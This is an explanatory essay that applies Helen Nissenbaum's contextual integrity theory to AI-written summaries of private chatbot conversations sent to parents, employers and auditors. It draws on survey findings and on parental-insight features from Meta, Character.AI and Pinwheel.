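# Summarizing Private AI Conversations for Parents, Employers and Auditors

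## The overseers, the kinds of summary, and contextual integrity

A summary of a private AI conversation is a short account of what a person, the monitored user, discussed with a chatbot. Another AI model usually writes it for an overseer, such as a parent, employer or auditor, who took no part in the conversation. The summary can range from a single word to a full page, and it can cover one person or a million.

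Chatbot conversations are often sensitive. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 US users of ChatGPT and found that 82% rated these conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. Still, 47.0% had discussed health and wellness with the chatbot, 35.3% personal finances and 12.7% legal questions.

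Parents want summaries for a child's safety, hoping to learn of self-harm, an eating disorder or a dangerous contact in time to act. Employers want them for data security and conduct, since staff can paste confidential files into an assistant or use it to break company rules. Auditors, who may be regulators, outside evaluators or a developer's own safety staff, want to learn how an AI system behaves in use and normally have no interest in who any one user is. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio* that testing before release does not meet that need because testers find only the problems they think to look for. Their employer, the AI developer Anthropic, has records of actual use, but people send millions of messages a day, far more than reviewers could read. Using Clio, a tool that summarizes conversations in bulk, Anthropic's staff found and banned a network of automated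 accounts that were producing search-engine spam. The paper describes such coordinated misuse as invisible in any single conversation.

### Three conversations and four kinds of summary

Three invented conversations illustrate the differences. In the first, a 15-year-old asks a chatbot for help with a school essay on depression and, partway through, mentions skipping meals. In the second, an employee asks the company's AI assistant to draft a grievance, asks how medical leave works, and pastes in a client list. In the third, an adult with a consumer account discusses the possibility of bankruptcy. No parent or employer oversees that account, so the most likely overseer is an auditor.

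An aggregate summary reveals less about any one person than the other kinds do. It describes a pattern across many people's conversations without singling anyone out. The bankruptcy conversation would be counted in a line such as "personal debt: 2% of conversations this month". Clio produces summaries of this kind. One of its groupings, on aging populations and elderly care, was more common in conversations in other languages than in English. But an aggregate summary of a five-person team may come close to naming someone. Tamkin and colleagues treat as private anything that could identify even a small group, such as a business of 15 people.

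An alert is a message that goes out only when a conversation meets a set test, such as signs of self-harm. The parent of the 15-year-old might receive the words "possible disordered eating" and, in most months, nothing whatever. (Silence is informative too. It means that no conversation met the test, or that the test missed one.)

A topic list names only the subjects discussed, such as "depression, essay writing, meals". It arrives whether or not anything is wrong, so over a year it exposes much more of a person's life than alerts do. A narrative summary, a short prose account of what one person discussed, exposes the most because it connects the subjects. An employer who reads "The employee drafted a grievance, asked about medical leave and shared client records" learns of a dispute, a possible illness and a security lapse, and may infer that they are related.

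This order holds for ordinary use over time but can fail for a single message. One alert may contain the most sensitive fact a user shares all year, and a topic list whose only entry is "bankruptcy" leaves the reader little to guess.

Fidelity is the degree to which an overseer would reach the same judgment from the summary as from the full conversation. A parent who reads "depression, essay writing, meals" may conclude that the child is depressed or is only doing homework, while someone who read the conversation would worry about the skipped meals. Distortion is any omission, invention, or change of emphasis or severity that lowers fidelity. Not every omission does. If the parent wants to know whether the child is eating, an alert that leaves out the essay can still have high fidelity. An alert that describes skipped meals as "an eating disorder" is a distortion.

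Leakage is information that a summary reveals, directly or by inference, beyond what its recipient should have. Even a perfectly accurate summary can leak. If the employer has a legitimate interest only in the client list, the clause about medical leave is leakage even though it is true. A researcher could measure fidelity by giving the summary to some readers and the conversation to others and comparing their judgments. That comparison would not settle what the employer *should* have, because that is a question about norms and requires a theory of privacy.

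### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity is Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, began with kinds of public surveillance that troubled people but that the prominent theories of privacy dealt with badly, such as closed-circuit television, shopper cards and biometrics. She built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "spheres of justice" and argued that gathering and passing on information must suit the context it comes from.

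The 2004 article has two types of norm, which Zimmer (2005) illustrates in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*. Norms of appropriateness govern what people may properly reveal in a setting. For example, patients tell a doctor about their bodies but not their investments, and clients do the reverse with a financial adviser. Norms of distribution govern where the information may go afterwards. Close friends tell each other almost anything, but it is still wrong for one of them to repeat it to a third person. Breaching either type of norm violates contextual integrity. Summaries for overseers always involve norms of distribution. Even if it was proper for the 15-year-old to mention meals to a chatbot, whether a summary may pass the remark on to a parent is a separate question.

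#### The five parameters

Nissenbaum's book on the theory, *Privacy in Context* (2010), gave these norms a fuller structure. An information flow has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the kind of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information is passed on). Some of her texts group the sender, recipient and subject as "actors" and so count three parameters, but the content is the same.

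Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, gives the example of a mortgage applicant who signs a waiver that lets the bank obtain a credit report from the credit bureau Equifax. The bureau is the sender, the bank is the recipient, and the applicant is the subject. The fields of the report are the kind of information, and the transmission principle is "with the information subject's signed waiver". Changing any one of these values makes it a different flow. For example, it would be inappropriate for the applicant's landlord to receive the same report under the same waiver.

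The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five, and Nissenbaum compares it to a sluicegate. She gives these examples in extracts from the 2010 book posted on a page of Internet2, a US research-network consortium: confidentiality, reciprocity, entitlement, compulsion, need, notice, consent and sale. Overseers appeal to several of these. A parent may claim to be entitled to know, an employer may make disclosure a condition of the job, and an auditor may claim to need the information. Nissenbaum (2019) points out in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that consent itself varies, since it may have to come from a parent or guardian instead of the subject.

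In the same article she insists that a description of a flow must specify all five values. Two large vignette studies she ran with Kirsten Martin support this, showing that people can interpret an incomplete description in quite different ways. "Parents can see their child's AI activity" is incomplete because it doesn't specify what they see or on what condition. The theory may also need a sixth parameter. The computer scientist Anupam Datta urged her to add how the recipient uses the information, and Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded. An employer, for example, can use an alert about a pasted client list to recover the data or to build a case for dismissal, and the original five parameters can be the same for both uses.

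#### Where the norms come from

Norms belong to contexts, which are areas of social life such as healthcare, education, family and work. Each context has its own roles, activities and, above all, purposes. The norms may be explicit or tacit, set by law or only by habit, and they vary across cultures and periods. Nissenbaum justifies them partly by the purpose of the context. For example, patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to doctors or avoid them, which harms their own health and other people's, so confidentiality serves the purpose of medicine as well as the patient.

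A technology is not a context in this sense. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, denies that "online" is a single setting with one set of rules. A customer can expect the same confidentiality from a bank on the web, by telephone or at the counter. Where an online activity has no exact precedent, she looks for an established activity with a similar function. She compares using a search engine to doing research in a library, and concludes that search histories should be kept strictly confidential and perhaps deleted promptly, as many public libraries do with their own records.

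By the same reasoning, "chatting with an AI" is not a context. The employee's conversation touches on the handling of client data, a workplace dispute and health, and people have different expectations about who may know about each. These remain separate contexts even though the employer pays for the assistant, since Nissenbaum argued in 2015 against letting a company's business model define the context. The 15-year-old's conversation starts as schoolwork and, within a sentence, becomes more like a talk with a school nurse.

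Nissenbaum gives existing norms the benefit of the doubt because she thinks they reflect a settled compromise among many interests. She anticipates the objection that practices often become settled because powerful people prefer them, but answers only that she hopes careful evaluation will expose such cases. The objection is strongest in the workplace, where employers largely write the rules.

#### Why privacy is neither secrecy nor control

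Nissenbaum rejects the common view that information is either secret or public, and that anything no longer secret is open to all. On that view, the 15-year-old gave up any claim on the remark about meals by typing it into a company's service. In one of Nissenbaum's counterexamples, fellow shoppers can see into someone's cart, but a data broker who records every cart is doing something different. In another, any passer-by can see the people on a street, but those people can't see who is watching them through a street camera, so the transmission principle of reciprocity no longer holds.

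Equating privacy with secrecy also means counting too many disclosures as losses of privacy. Nissenbaum argues in the 2019 article that an appropriate flow of information does not reduce privacy. An alert to a parent that fits the norms between parents and teenagers is therefore not an intrusion, even a justified one. If privacy meant stopping information, every alert would reduce the child's privacy, and the only question would be whether the added safety justified the loss.

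The other rival view, that privacy is control over one's own data, underlies the consent boxes on websites. In the 2010 book, Nissenbaum writes that the right to privacy is neither a right to control personal information nor a right to restrict access to it. Control by the subject is one transmission principle among many. Doctors must report certain diseases to public health officials even if the patient objects, and Nissenbaum finds this acceptable because it supports the values of healthcare. Consent is also weak in practice. In the 2011 essay, Nissenbaum cites ample evidence that people neither read nor understand privacy policies, and doubts that they choose freely when refusing has serious consequences. One example is an employee who clicks "accept" on the first day of a job.

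Survey evidence gives consent more weight than she does. Tran and colleagues showed each of their 300 respondents 30 short scenarios in which someone shared the respondent's ChatGPT conversations, and varied seven factors at random. Asking for consent in advance, anonymizing the conversations and removing identifying details changed how appropriate people found the sharing. The recipient, the purpose, the topic and the country had no detectable effect. This fits poorly with a theory in which the recipient and the kind of information matter so much, but the result is less relevant here because the survey included no parents or employers as recipients. The recipients were organizations and researchers, including a hospital, an insurer and a big technology company, and they received whole conversations, not summaries. Tran and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have disliked any sharing,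 regardless of recipient. The survey is good evidence that users care about the conditions of a transfer, but it gives little reason to think a teenager would not mind whether a parent or a researcher read what was shared.

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, wrote some of the theory's norms as mathematical formulas. These allow or forbid sending information depending on whom it is about, how it is sent, and what people did before or must do afterwards. For example, a rule might let the company alert a parent only if it has already told the child that alerts exist. The formulas can express many of the privacy notions in US laws on health records, children's online data and financial records. Several questions about compliance can then be answered with standard procedures in temporal logic, which is used to reason about the order of events.

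### A summary is a new flow

Someone entitled to hold a conversation is not necessarily entitled to pass on a summary of it, because a summary is not just a smaller copy. The parameters show why. For the 15-year-old, they are as follows.

| Parameter | The conversation | An alert to a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The 15-year-old | The company that runs the chatbot |
| Recipient | The chatbot and the company that runs it | The parent |
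| Subject | The 15-year-old | The 15-year-old |
| Kind of information | Questions about an essay; a remark about meals | A possible health problem |
| Transmission principle | Offered freely, to get help | Disclosed because the conversation met a test for danger |

Only the subject stays the same. In an aggregate summary even that changes, from a person to a population.

Contextual integrity also applies to the employee's case, even though the employer owns the assistant and may store every word typed into it. Nissenbaum defines senders and recipients by role, so a security officer who learns of the client list and a line manager who learns of the grievance are different recipients, although both work for the same company. The subjects of the client list are the clients, not the employee.

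The kind of information changes most when the summary contains an inference. The 15-year-old wrote about skipping meals but never wrote "eating disorder". Nissenbaum describes such inferences as part of a data food chain, in which higher-order facts are derived from lower-order ones. Her best-known example is the retailer Target, whose analysts worked out from purchase records which customers were pregnant. Customers may accept that a shop knows what they bought and still be shocked that it knows they are pregnant. Nissenbaum argues that deriving a fact from other data does not necessarily change the norms that govern it, whereas companies tend to assume that if they lawfully hold the purchase records, they may use the conclusions as they like. Information about pregnancy remains subject to the norms for pregnancy, however anyone obtained it. She adds that there may even be a sound argument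 for tighter limits on the lower-order data because of what they can reveal. By the same argument, permission to store a chat about an essay does not include permission to report a suspected illness, and the remark about meals may itself deserve the protection people give to health information.

An overseer can also draw the inference unaided. Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, in which a priest lets slip that the first person to confess to him admitted a murder. Later, a guest at a party greets the priest and mentions having been the first to confess to him. Anyone who hears both remarks can infer that the guest confessed to murder, though neither remark says so. An overseer who sees "grievance" and "medical leave" on an employee's topic list can similarly combine them into a guess about the employee, which may be wrong.

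Many of these new flows have no settled norm. Families have long-standing expectations about diaries and telephone calls, but few about a machine that reads a teenager's schoolwork for signs of illness. The October 2026 paper *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* describes a similar gap for the police, in that earlier studies had applied contextual integrity to AI conversations and to privacy policies without setting conditions for companies that hand conversations to law enforcement. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, call a missing norm a lacuna and distinguish it from a breach, in which a flow departs from an existing norm. Neither a lacuna nor a breach makes a flow automatically wrong, so the analyst must still weigh its effects on the people involved and on the purposes of the family, workplace or other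 setting it came from.

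## Deciding whether a summary may be sent at all

Designers or overseers can use contextual integrity's procedure for judging new flows of information before any summary is sent. Nissenbaum's 2010 book lists nine steps, which amount to four tasks. The analyst describes the flow, finds the norm that already governs such flows, notes each departure from it, and judges whether the new flow serves the people involved and the purposes of the setting well enough to justify the departure.

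### The procedure

The description covers the five parameters of the summary, not those of the original conversation. One summary often contains several flows. If a report mentions a client list and a grievance, it contains two kinds of information, and sending it to two managers creates four flows to judge.

To find the established norm, the sender first has to decide which context the flow belongs to. Zimmer (2018), writing for a project on research ethics, restates Nissenbaum's advice to describe the context in familiar terms that are general enough to cover any smaller contexts within it. "The family" and "the workplace" fit this advice. "Teenagers' use of homework chatbots" is too narrow because people haven't had time to develop norms for it.

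The analyst then compares the new flow with the norm, parameter by parameter. In PrivaCI's *Interactive Glossary*, the analysis stops here if the two match. If they differ, the flow is a prima facie violation, meaning the analyst presumes it is wrong until someone justifies it.

Nissenbaum's 2019 article judges a flow of information by asking first about the interests of everyone affected, then about ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and finally about the purposes of the social context. Established norms are presumed sound, so whoever wants to send the summary has to justify it. The flow can also be changed rather than simply allowed or refused. Her suggestions include choosing recipients more carefully, requiring someone's authorization, and auditing.

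### Verdicts on the three conversations

For the 15-year-old, the proposed flow of information is an alert to a parent about possible disordered eating. One established norm is that a school nurse keeps a pupil's remarks private but tells a parent about a serious danger. The alert departs from this norm because it comes from a company that has never met the child and reports a machine's inference from one remark during schoolwork. It gives the parent a chance to act early, but the child may lose a place to ask awkward questions, and a false alarm would hurt both of them. Family life is meant to keep children safe and let them become independent, and a rare alert helps protect the child while barely limiting that independence.

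The company may send an alert if the signs are serious, the child knew beforehand that alerts exist, and the alert reports what the child wrote instead of naming an illness. Whether one remark about skipped meals is serious enough depends on the company's threshold. The company may not send a topic list or a narrative summary, because either would expose the essay and much else while adding little to the child's safety.

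The condition about naming an illness comes from clinical practice. *Technology as uncharted territory* (Mussgnug, 2024) extends contextual integrity from norms about information to a profession's other working norms. Mental health professionals rule out alternative explanations before settling on a diagnosis, and they weigh the benefits of an early diagnosis against the effects of a label. Mussgnug argues that AI tools that give the public even tentative indications of a disorder bypass these practices and can start a spiral of self-diagnosis that is hard to undo. A parent who reads "eating disorder" in an alert could start diagnosing the child in the same way.

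The employee's conversation needs three separate answers. The client list contains details that clients gave the company for a limited purpose. Companies already check where such records go, so an alert telling the security team that someone pasted the list into the assistant hardly departs from existing norms, and it protects the clients. The company may send the alert, and may include the employee's name if the team needs it to recover the data.

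The company should not, however, pass on the draft grievance or the question about medical leave, even where workplace law would allow it. Employees normally decide for themselves when to file a complaint, and the complaint may be about the manager who would read the summary. A grievance procedure works only if people can prepare a complaint safely. The question about medical leave hints at a health problem that the employee has not chosen to disclose.

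An auditor would receive an aggregate summary that counts the bankruptcy conversation as one case. People who discuss their debts with a financial adviser expect confidentiality, but they have little reason to object to a statistic in which nobody can recognize them. The auditor learns how people use the system, and the user risks very little as long as the group is large. The developer may send the statistic but not a narrative summary of this one person's debts, which the auditor does not need.

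### What a chatbot conversation resembles

These verdicts relied on comparisons with a nurse, a grievance procedure and a financial adviser, and another analyst could have chosen others. Choosing the comparison is the central difficulty in applying the theory to chatbots. People write to a chatbot alone, as in a diary. It answers sympathetically, like a friend, and gives advice about symptoms, like a clinician. It also looks things up, like a librarian, and at work it runs on the employer's system, like office mail. Each comparison has its own norm, so the choice can change the verdict.

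| Comparison | Usual norm | Remark about meals, to a parent | Draft grievance, to an employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diary | Nobody else reads it without permission | Send nothing | Send nothing |
| Friend | Keep confidences, but get help in an emergency | Send an alert in an emergency | Send nothing |
| Clinician | Keep confidences, with set exceptions for danger | Send an alert if an exception applies | Send nothing |
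| Reference desk | Keep questions confidential and delete records early | Send nothing | Send nothing |
| Office mail | The system's owner may inspect it under a stated policy | A parent who owns the account may read everything | The employer may read it |

The choice of comparison matters less for the bankruptcy statistic. Libraries count the questions they receive and clinics publish figures on illness, so only the diary comparison clearly rules out sending it.

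People use chatbots for several purposes, which supports more than one comparison. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 96% of respondents used ChatGPT to search for information, 53% for help with work, 52% for advice and 26.7% for mental health support. They rated chatbot conversations about as sensitive as their browsing history, more sensitive than email, and less sensitive than text messages or phone calls. By that measure, the conversations are most like questions at a reference desk and somewhat more sensitive than office mail, although their sensitivity alone doesn't determine who may read them.

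A single product can serve several functions. In her 2011 essay, Nissenbaum describes time on a social network as a mixture of intimate, political and professional life. An analyst can therefore choose a separate comparison for each part of a conversation, treating the essay questions as a visit to the reference desk and the remark about meals as a talk with a nurse.

How a company describes its product also matters. Nissenbaum argues that a company that calls its service a university or a medical center invites people to judge it by the norms of those institutions. Mussgnug reasons similarly about mental health chatbots, whose makers promise something comparable to therapy while sharing users' data for purposes such as targeted marketing. By this argument, a company that sells a chatbot to teenagers as a companion cannot defend its summaries by comparing them to office mail.

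Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, objects to borrowing norms at all. On this view, norms get their authority from the context that shaped them, so a library's norms have none on the web. People can also choose a comparison to suit the conclusion they want. Newspapers, broadcasters and telephone directories are public stores of information, as libraries are, but their norm is open access, and under that norm tracking web searches might seem acceptable. This example is weaker than the argument, because open access applies to a newspaper's contents, not to records of who read which article. But the argument fits chatbots well, since an employer could compare a chatbot conversation to office mail, a privacy advocate could compare it to a diary, and neither comparison would be absurd.

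A convenient comparison does the most harm when it makes the new flow match a norm. Prégent points out that the analysis then stops, and nobody asks whether the flow is justified. The remedy is to try every plausible comparison and continue to the evaluation whenever they give different results. Nissenbaum's view allows this, since she now holds that an evaluation does not need to start from an established counterpart.

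For the grievance, four of the five comparisons lead to the same answer. Office mail is the exception, but the purpose of a grievance procedure outweighs it. The comparisons are more evenly split on the remark about meals. That leaves an alert, which would help keep the child safe in a real emergency and respect the child's independence by not letting a parent read everything.

### Objections to contextual integrity

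Some critics object to the weight the theory gives to existing norms. Prégent summarizes an argument by the legal scholar Lisa Austin that once a society is used to public surveillance, the theory can no longer explain what is wrong with it. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel worries about technologies that reinforce old injustices. Nissenbaum agrees that a theory that resisted every departure from existing norms would be far too conservative, partly because many new flows of information are beneficial. She therefore gives existing norms only a presumption in their favor.

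Mussgnug defends what he calls a measured conservatism because norms often reflect lessons from past failures. The ethical principles of medical research, for example, followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. This is a good reason to make people justify departing from a norm, but a presumption in favor of existing norms does not help everyone equally. It protects the 15-year-old, since families have no tradition of receiving machine-written reports. In the office it favors employers, who have long been able to inspect mail on their own systems, so the analyst should rely more on the evaluation than on the norm in that setting.

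Others doubt that analysts can agree on what the context is or what it is for. The sociologist James Rule, whose argument Prégent adopts, thinks that even reasonable observers will rarely agree on which norm should prevail. One observer may hold that American health care exists to relieve suffering, and another, looking at its markets, that it exists to deliver drugs and diagnoses efficiently. Norms have conflicted even in libraries, where the profession's code promised readers confidentiality but the USA Patriot Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, gave the government access to borrowing records.

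Nissenbaum concedes that the purposes of a context are often its most disputed feature. She does answer companies that describe everything they sell as commerce. Drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, she notes that people pay for doctors and schools and still expect them to do more than pursue profit. That does not answer Rule's general point, which seems correct. Two careful analysts may reach different verdicts on the same summary, and the procedure can at most show which choice led them to disagree.

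A more radical objection is that some technologies leave no settled norms to apply. Prégent argues that inventions such as the World Wide Web and the contraceptive pill changed the norms and values of their settings so deeply that people could have used contextual integrity to judge them only in retrospect. Nissenbaum admits that the relevant norm sometimes cannot be found, and adds that other theories of privacy do no better. In such cases she starts from the purposes of the setting. When a politician's website first let citizens respond, no rule covered the data visitors left behind, so Nissenbaum derived a norm from the fact that frank political discussion needs freedom from monitoring.

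Mussgnug argues that AI usually enters areas that already have norms, and that treating these areas as new gives developers an excuse to ignore norms that already bind them. He quotes the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn, who joked that if using a computer made a problem one of computer ethics, robbing someone with a scalpel would be a problem of medical ethics.

The disagreement doesn't extend to every AI assistant. Prégent sees no problem in using the theory to judge virtual assistants that join an existing health care practice, and an employer's AI assistant seems similar. A teenager confiding in a general-purpose chatbot is closer to the hard cases. But children needed both safety and independence long before chatbots existed, so an analyst can still argue from the purposes of family life, though with less confidence about any particular norm.

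### What users find appropriate

Tran and colleagues surveyed users to test some of these ideas. All respondents were adults who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Their average age was 36, and men, Democrats and college graduates were over-represented. In each of 30 scenarios, the respondent's conversations went to one of seven recipients, in one of three places, for one of eight purposes. Each scenario also stated which conversations the recipient got, whether anyone had asked or told the respondent about the collection, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether they still contained identifying details.

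Respondents rated each scenario from 0 to 100, both for how appropriate it was and for how much it would concern them. They generally disliked the sharing, with mean ratings of 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern across 9,000 judgments. The table gives the estimated effects on appropriateness.

| Change in the scenario | Effect in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody told the respondent, instead of asking for consent | −4.15 | 0.76 |
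| Someone told the respondent, instead of asking for consent | −0.37 | 0.71 |
| Identifying details left in | −2.03 | 0.59 |
| Conversations not anonymous | −1.36 | 0.58 |
| Another recipient instead of a hospital | −0.23 to +1.28 | about 1.1 |
| Another purpose instead of improving users' experience | −1.41 to +0.41 | about 1.1 |
| One kind of conversation instead of all of them | −1.50 to +1.47 | 0.8 to 1.0 |

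The estimates and standard errors are the figures to rely on, because some of the printed *t* and *p* values do not match them. For telling instead of asking, for example, the paper prints a *t* value of −5.42, but the estimate and standard error give −0.52. The paper's two appropriateness estimates for location repeat figures from the rows for recipients, so the table here omits location.

The three safeguards (consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details) had only small effects. The model's estimate for sharing conversations with a US hospital is about 41 points with all three safeguards and about 34 with none. Both are below the midpoint of the scale.

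Respondents made no detectable distinction between a company that asked them and one that only told them, so the four-point effect of consent measures the difference between knowing and not knowing. The scenarios also did not specify whether a respondent who was asked had agreed.

#### The missing effect of the recipient

The finding that the recipient had no effect fits poorly with contextual integrity. A small sample doesn't explain it, because the standard errors make it unlikely that any of the other six recipients differed from the hospital by more than about three and a half points on average. Tran and colleagues had expected insurers and big technology companies to cause more concern.

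However, the theory's main prediction is about combinations. A hospital is a suitable recipient for conversations about health but a poor one for conversations about a job, and the reverse might be true of an employer. The statistical models estimated each recipient's average effect across every kind of conversation and every purpose, even odd pairings such as a hospital that personalizes advertising. Strong reactions to particular combinations could cancel out in these averages. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could not isolate more complex flows without raising the risk of false positives. Their data are public, so other researchers could look for these combinations.

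Hasty reading may have contributed too. In a pilot, Tran and colleagues made participants spend at least five seconds on each scenario. The rule lengthened the survey noticeably and lowered participants' approval of the survey, so the researchers dropped it. Without the rule, some people had evidently been reading very fast. The recipient, location and purpose were in the opening sentence, while each safeguard had its own sentence. But the kind of conversation also had its own sentence and still showed no effect, so haste cannot be the whole explanation.

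By contrast, Nissenbaum says her earlier vignette studies with Kirsten Martin showed that people pay attention to all five parameters, so the missing effect is more likely to reflect the survey's design than a failure of the theory. The result does count against the simpler belief that users will accept sharing if the recipient is respectable or the cause is good. Charitable foundations scored no better than big technology companies, and studying the risks of AI did not score detectably higher than personalizing advertising. Auditors should therefore expect their good intentions to do little to make sharing acceptable to users.

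### Consent under authority

Unlike the recipients in the survey, parents and employers normally know whose conversations a summary describes, so anonymity cannot help. Removing identifying details can protect other people, such as the clients on the employee's list, but not the monitored user. An auditor can use all three safeguards, but parents and employers have to rely mostly on consent from someone they have power over.

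The usual solution for children is to ask a guardian for consent. But when the summary is for a parent, that parent would be approving their own request, which does nothing to protect the child. The child's agreement is worth more, though it is hard to refuse a parent who pays for the phone and can take it away. A 15-year-old who agrees in September also cannot foresee what they will want to ask in March.

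An employee who refuses to let summaries be sent may lose access to a tool the job requires, or the job itself, so a signed consent form is weak evidence that the employee chose freely. The employee also cannot consent on behalf of clients discussed in the conversations.

Better notices would help only a little. Nissenbaum describes a transparency paradox, in which people don't read a notice that covers every detail, but a short one leaves out the details that matter. A child can easily understand "Your parent may receive safety alerts" and still not know which remarks trigger an alert, who else sees it, or how long the company keeps it.

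Consent works better in medicine, even though few patients fully understand an operation before agreeing to it. Nissenbaum attributes this to the assurances that accompany the consent form, including doctors' long training, certification, oversight by peers and professional codes. Patients sign because they trust that system. A child's or employee's agreement would likewise mean more if some limits applied regardless of what the person had signed. For instance, a company could refuse to give parents anything beyond alerts about stated dangers, or an employer could bar line managers from requesting summaries of their own staff's conversations.

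The survey cannot show how much difference a child's or an employee's consent would make. It does suggest that even people who are not free to refuse should be told, because notice raised respondents' ratings about as much as asking permission did. Notice should come before the conversation, while the user can still decide what to write, although knowing about the summary may change what people are willing to ask. Notice is still a weak justification because it raised the ratings so little, and it does not make a summary acceptable if the summary fails the test on other grounds.

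## What to show a parent

By the reasoning so far, a company may alert the parent of the 15-year-old to a serious danger but may not send a topic list or a narrative summary of the conversation about depression. Several companies already show parents more than that. Their products differ in how much they disclose, who decides to disclose it, and whether the child knows.

### What the products send

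Meta's April 2026 announcement, *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*, introduced an Insights tab in the parental supervision tools of Facebook, Messenger and Instagram. The tab lists the topics a teenager has asked the Meta AI assistant about in that app over the past seven days. A parent can tap a topic to see the categories within it, such as fitness, physical health and mental health.

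Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* lists all 16 topics, including School, Relationships, Spirituality and Vehicles. The tab shows at most ten at a time. Parents see neither the teenager's messages nor the assistant's replies, and the teenager can see the same topics as the parent. Meta extended the list to its separate Meta AI app in October 2026, as Hutchinson reported in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026). Since July 2026, Meta has also told parents who use Instagram supervision if their teenager discusses suicide or self-harm with the assistant, according to its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*.

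Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, reports to parents on time instead of topics. When the weekly report launched in March 2025, it listed a child's average daily time on the service, the characters the child used most and the time spent with each, according to THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). It included no chat logs. A character's name can still suggest what the conversations were about, since a parent who reads that a child spent four hours with "Therapist" can guess what the child wanted.

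The teenager has to invite the parent to receive this report, according to the Character.AI Safety Center as of May 2026, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Teen-Initiated Parental Insights Tool*, part of an archive of companies' terms. To stop sharing, the teenager can ask to remove the parent's address, but the parent must confirm the removal. The report now covers less than it used to because users under 18 have been unable to hold open-ended chats with the characters since 25 November 2025, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. They can still make videos and stories, and parents can still get reports on their activity and time.

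Pinwheel, which makes phones for children, sells something close to a narrative summary, though it covers text messages with other people rather than chatbot conversations. *Quickly Understand Your Child’s Text Conversations With Our New AI Tool* describes how a parent chooses the last 20, 50 or 100 messages and gets an account of their tone, main topics and any patterns that might need attention. Pinwheel offers the tool as a time-saver, because parents can already read every message. But the child still loses some practical privacy, because a parent who would never scroll through 100 messages can now learn the gist in seconds. The summary also covers messages from the child's friends, who may not know it exists.

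A full transcript needs no special product. A parent who has the child's phone or password can open the chat history and read it.

| | Meta's topic list | Character.AI's weekly report | Pinwheel's narrative summary | Full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Meta | Character.AI | Pinwheel | The service, through the child's phone or account |
| Recipient | A parent who supervises the account | Any parent or guardian the teenager invites | A parent with access to Pinwheel's portal | Whoever opens the chat history |
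| Subject | The teenager | The teenager | The child and the people the child texts | The child and anyone the child mentions |
| Kind of information | Broad topics of questions | Time spent and characters used | Tone, topics and patterns in text messages | Every message and reply |
| Transmission principle | Available while supervision is on | The teenager's invitation, until the parent confirms its end | The parent's request | The parent's authority over the phone or account |
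| What the child knows | Can see the same topics | Sets up the report | Pinwheel's announcement mentions no notice to the child | Whatever the parent chooses to tell |

Character.AI's arrangement gives the teenager the most say. Meta's has some reciprocity, one of Nissenbaum's transmission principles, because the teenager can check what the parent sees. If a parent reads a transcript, the child may never find out.

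### The depression essay in Meta's categories

Suppose the 15-year-old had written to Meta AI. The questions for the essay could fall under School, Academics, Writing or Health and Well-being. The remark about skipped meals could also fall under Health and Well-being, or under Lifestyle, which includes food and drink. Meta gives a request for an easy after-school snack as an example of a Lifestyle question. The most worrying sentence in the conversation could therefore reach the parent under Lifestyle, which also covers fashion and holidays.

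If the parent does see Health and Well-being, they learn almost nothing more by tapping it. According to the help page, a question about any sub-topic brings up the main topic with all its possible sub-topics, which here are physical health, emotional health, healthcare, and substance use and recovery. A school essay on depression, a plea for help and a question about a sprained ankle would all produce the same entry. The parent therefore couldn't tell whether the child had asked about mental health, though the April announcement suggests otherwise by listing it among the categories there.

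This rule reduces leakage, because the parent can't tell whether the child asked about mental health. It can also cause distortion, because a parent who hasn't read the help page may see "substance use and recovery" and assume that the child asked about drugs.

A parent still would not know whether to act from a more exact label such as "mental health," because it applies both to a child writing an essay on the subject and to a child in crisis. The label would also reveal something sensitive about the child.

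Meta's list of topics for parents leaves out prompts that are too short or lack the context to categorize, and a desperate message may well have both problems. The list does include questions that the assistant declined to answer. Meta AI does not discuss eating disorders with teenagers and points them to other help where appropriate, so a parent may see that topic even though the teenager got no answer.

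The list also covers only what the teenager asked. If the assistant gave a dieting teenager bad advice about food, the parent would see the topic of the question but not the advice.

Meta hopes that parents will use the topics to start conversations, and it suggests that they look at the list with their teenager. It does not present the list mainly as a safety tool. A vague list may be good enough to start a conversation, but Meta also suggests starting one by asking the teenager to show how they use AI, which requires no list.

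### What parents ask for

Most parents in the one detailed interview study would rather have alerts. For *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 about 12 short exchanges between a child and a chatbot. A language model wrote 160 exchanges, which the researchers cut to 66 distinct ones. Four other parents rated these, and the researchers kept 12 that the raters found realistic but disagreed about. In one, a child asks how to start a small fire in a bedroom without getting caught, and in another, a child writes "I love you."

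Twenty of the 24 parents wanted alerts about worrying activity, 13 wanted full transcripts to read afterwards, and 8 wanted summaries. The groups overlap because parents often wanted an alert first and a transcript or summary later. One parent asked for a weekly summary of keyword topics without immediate alerts, which is close to what Meta now offers.

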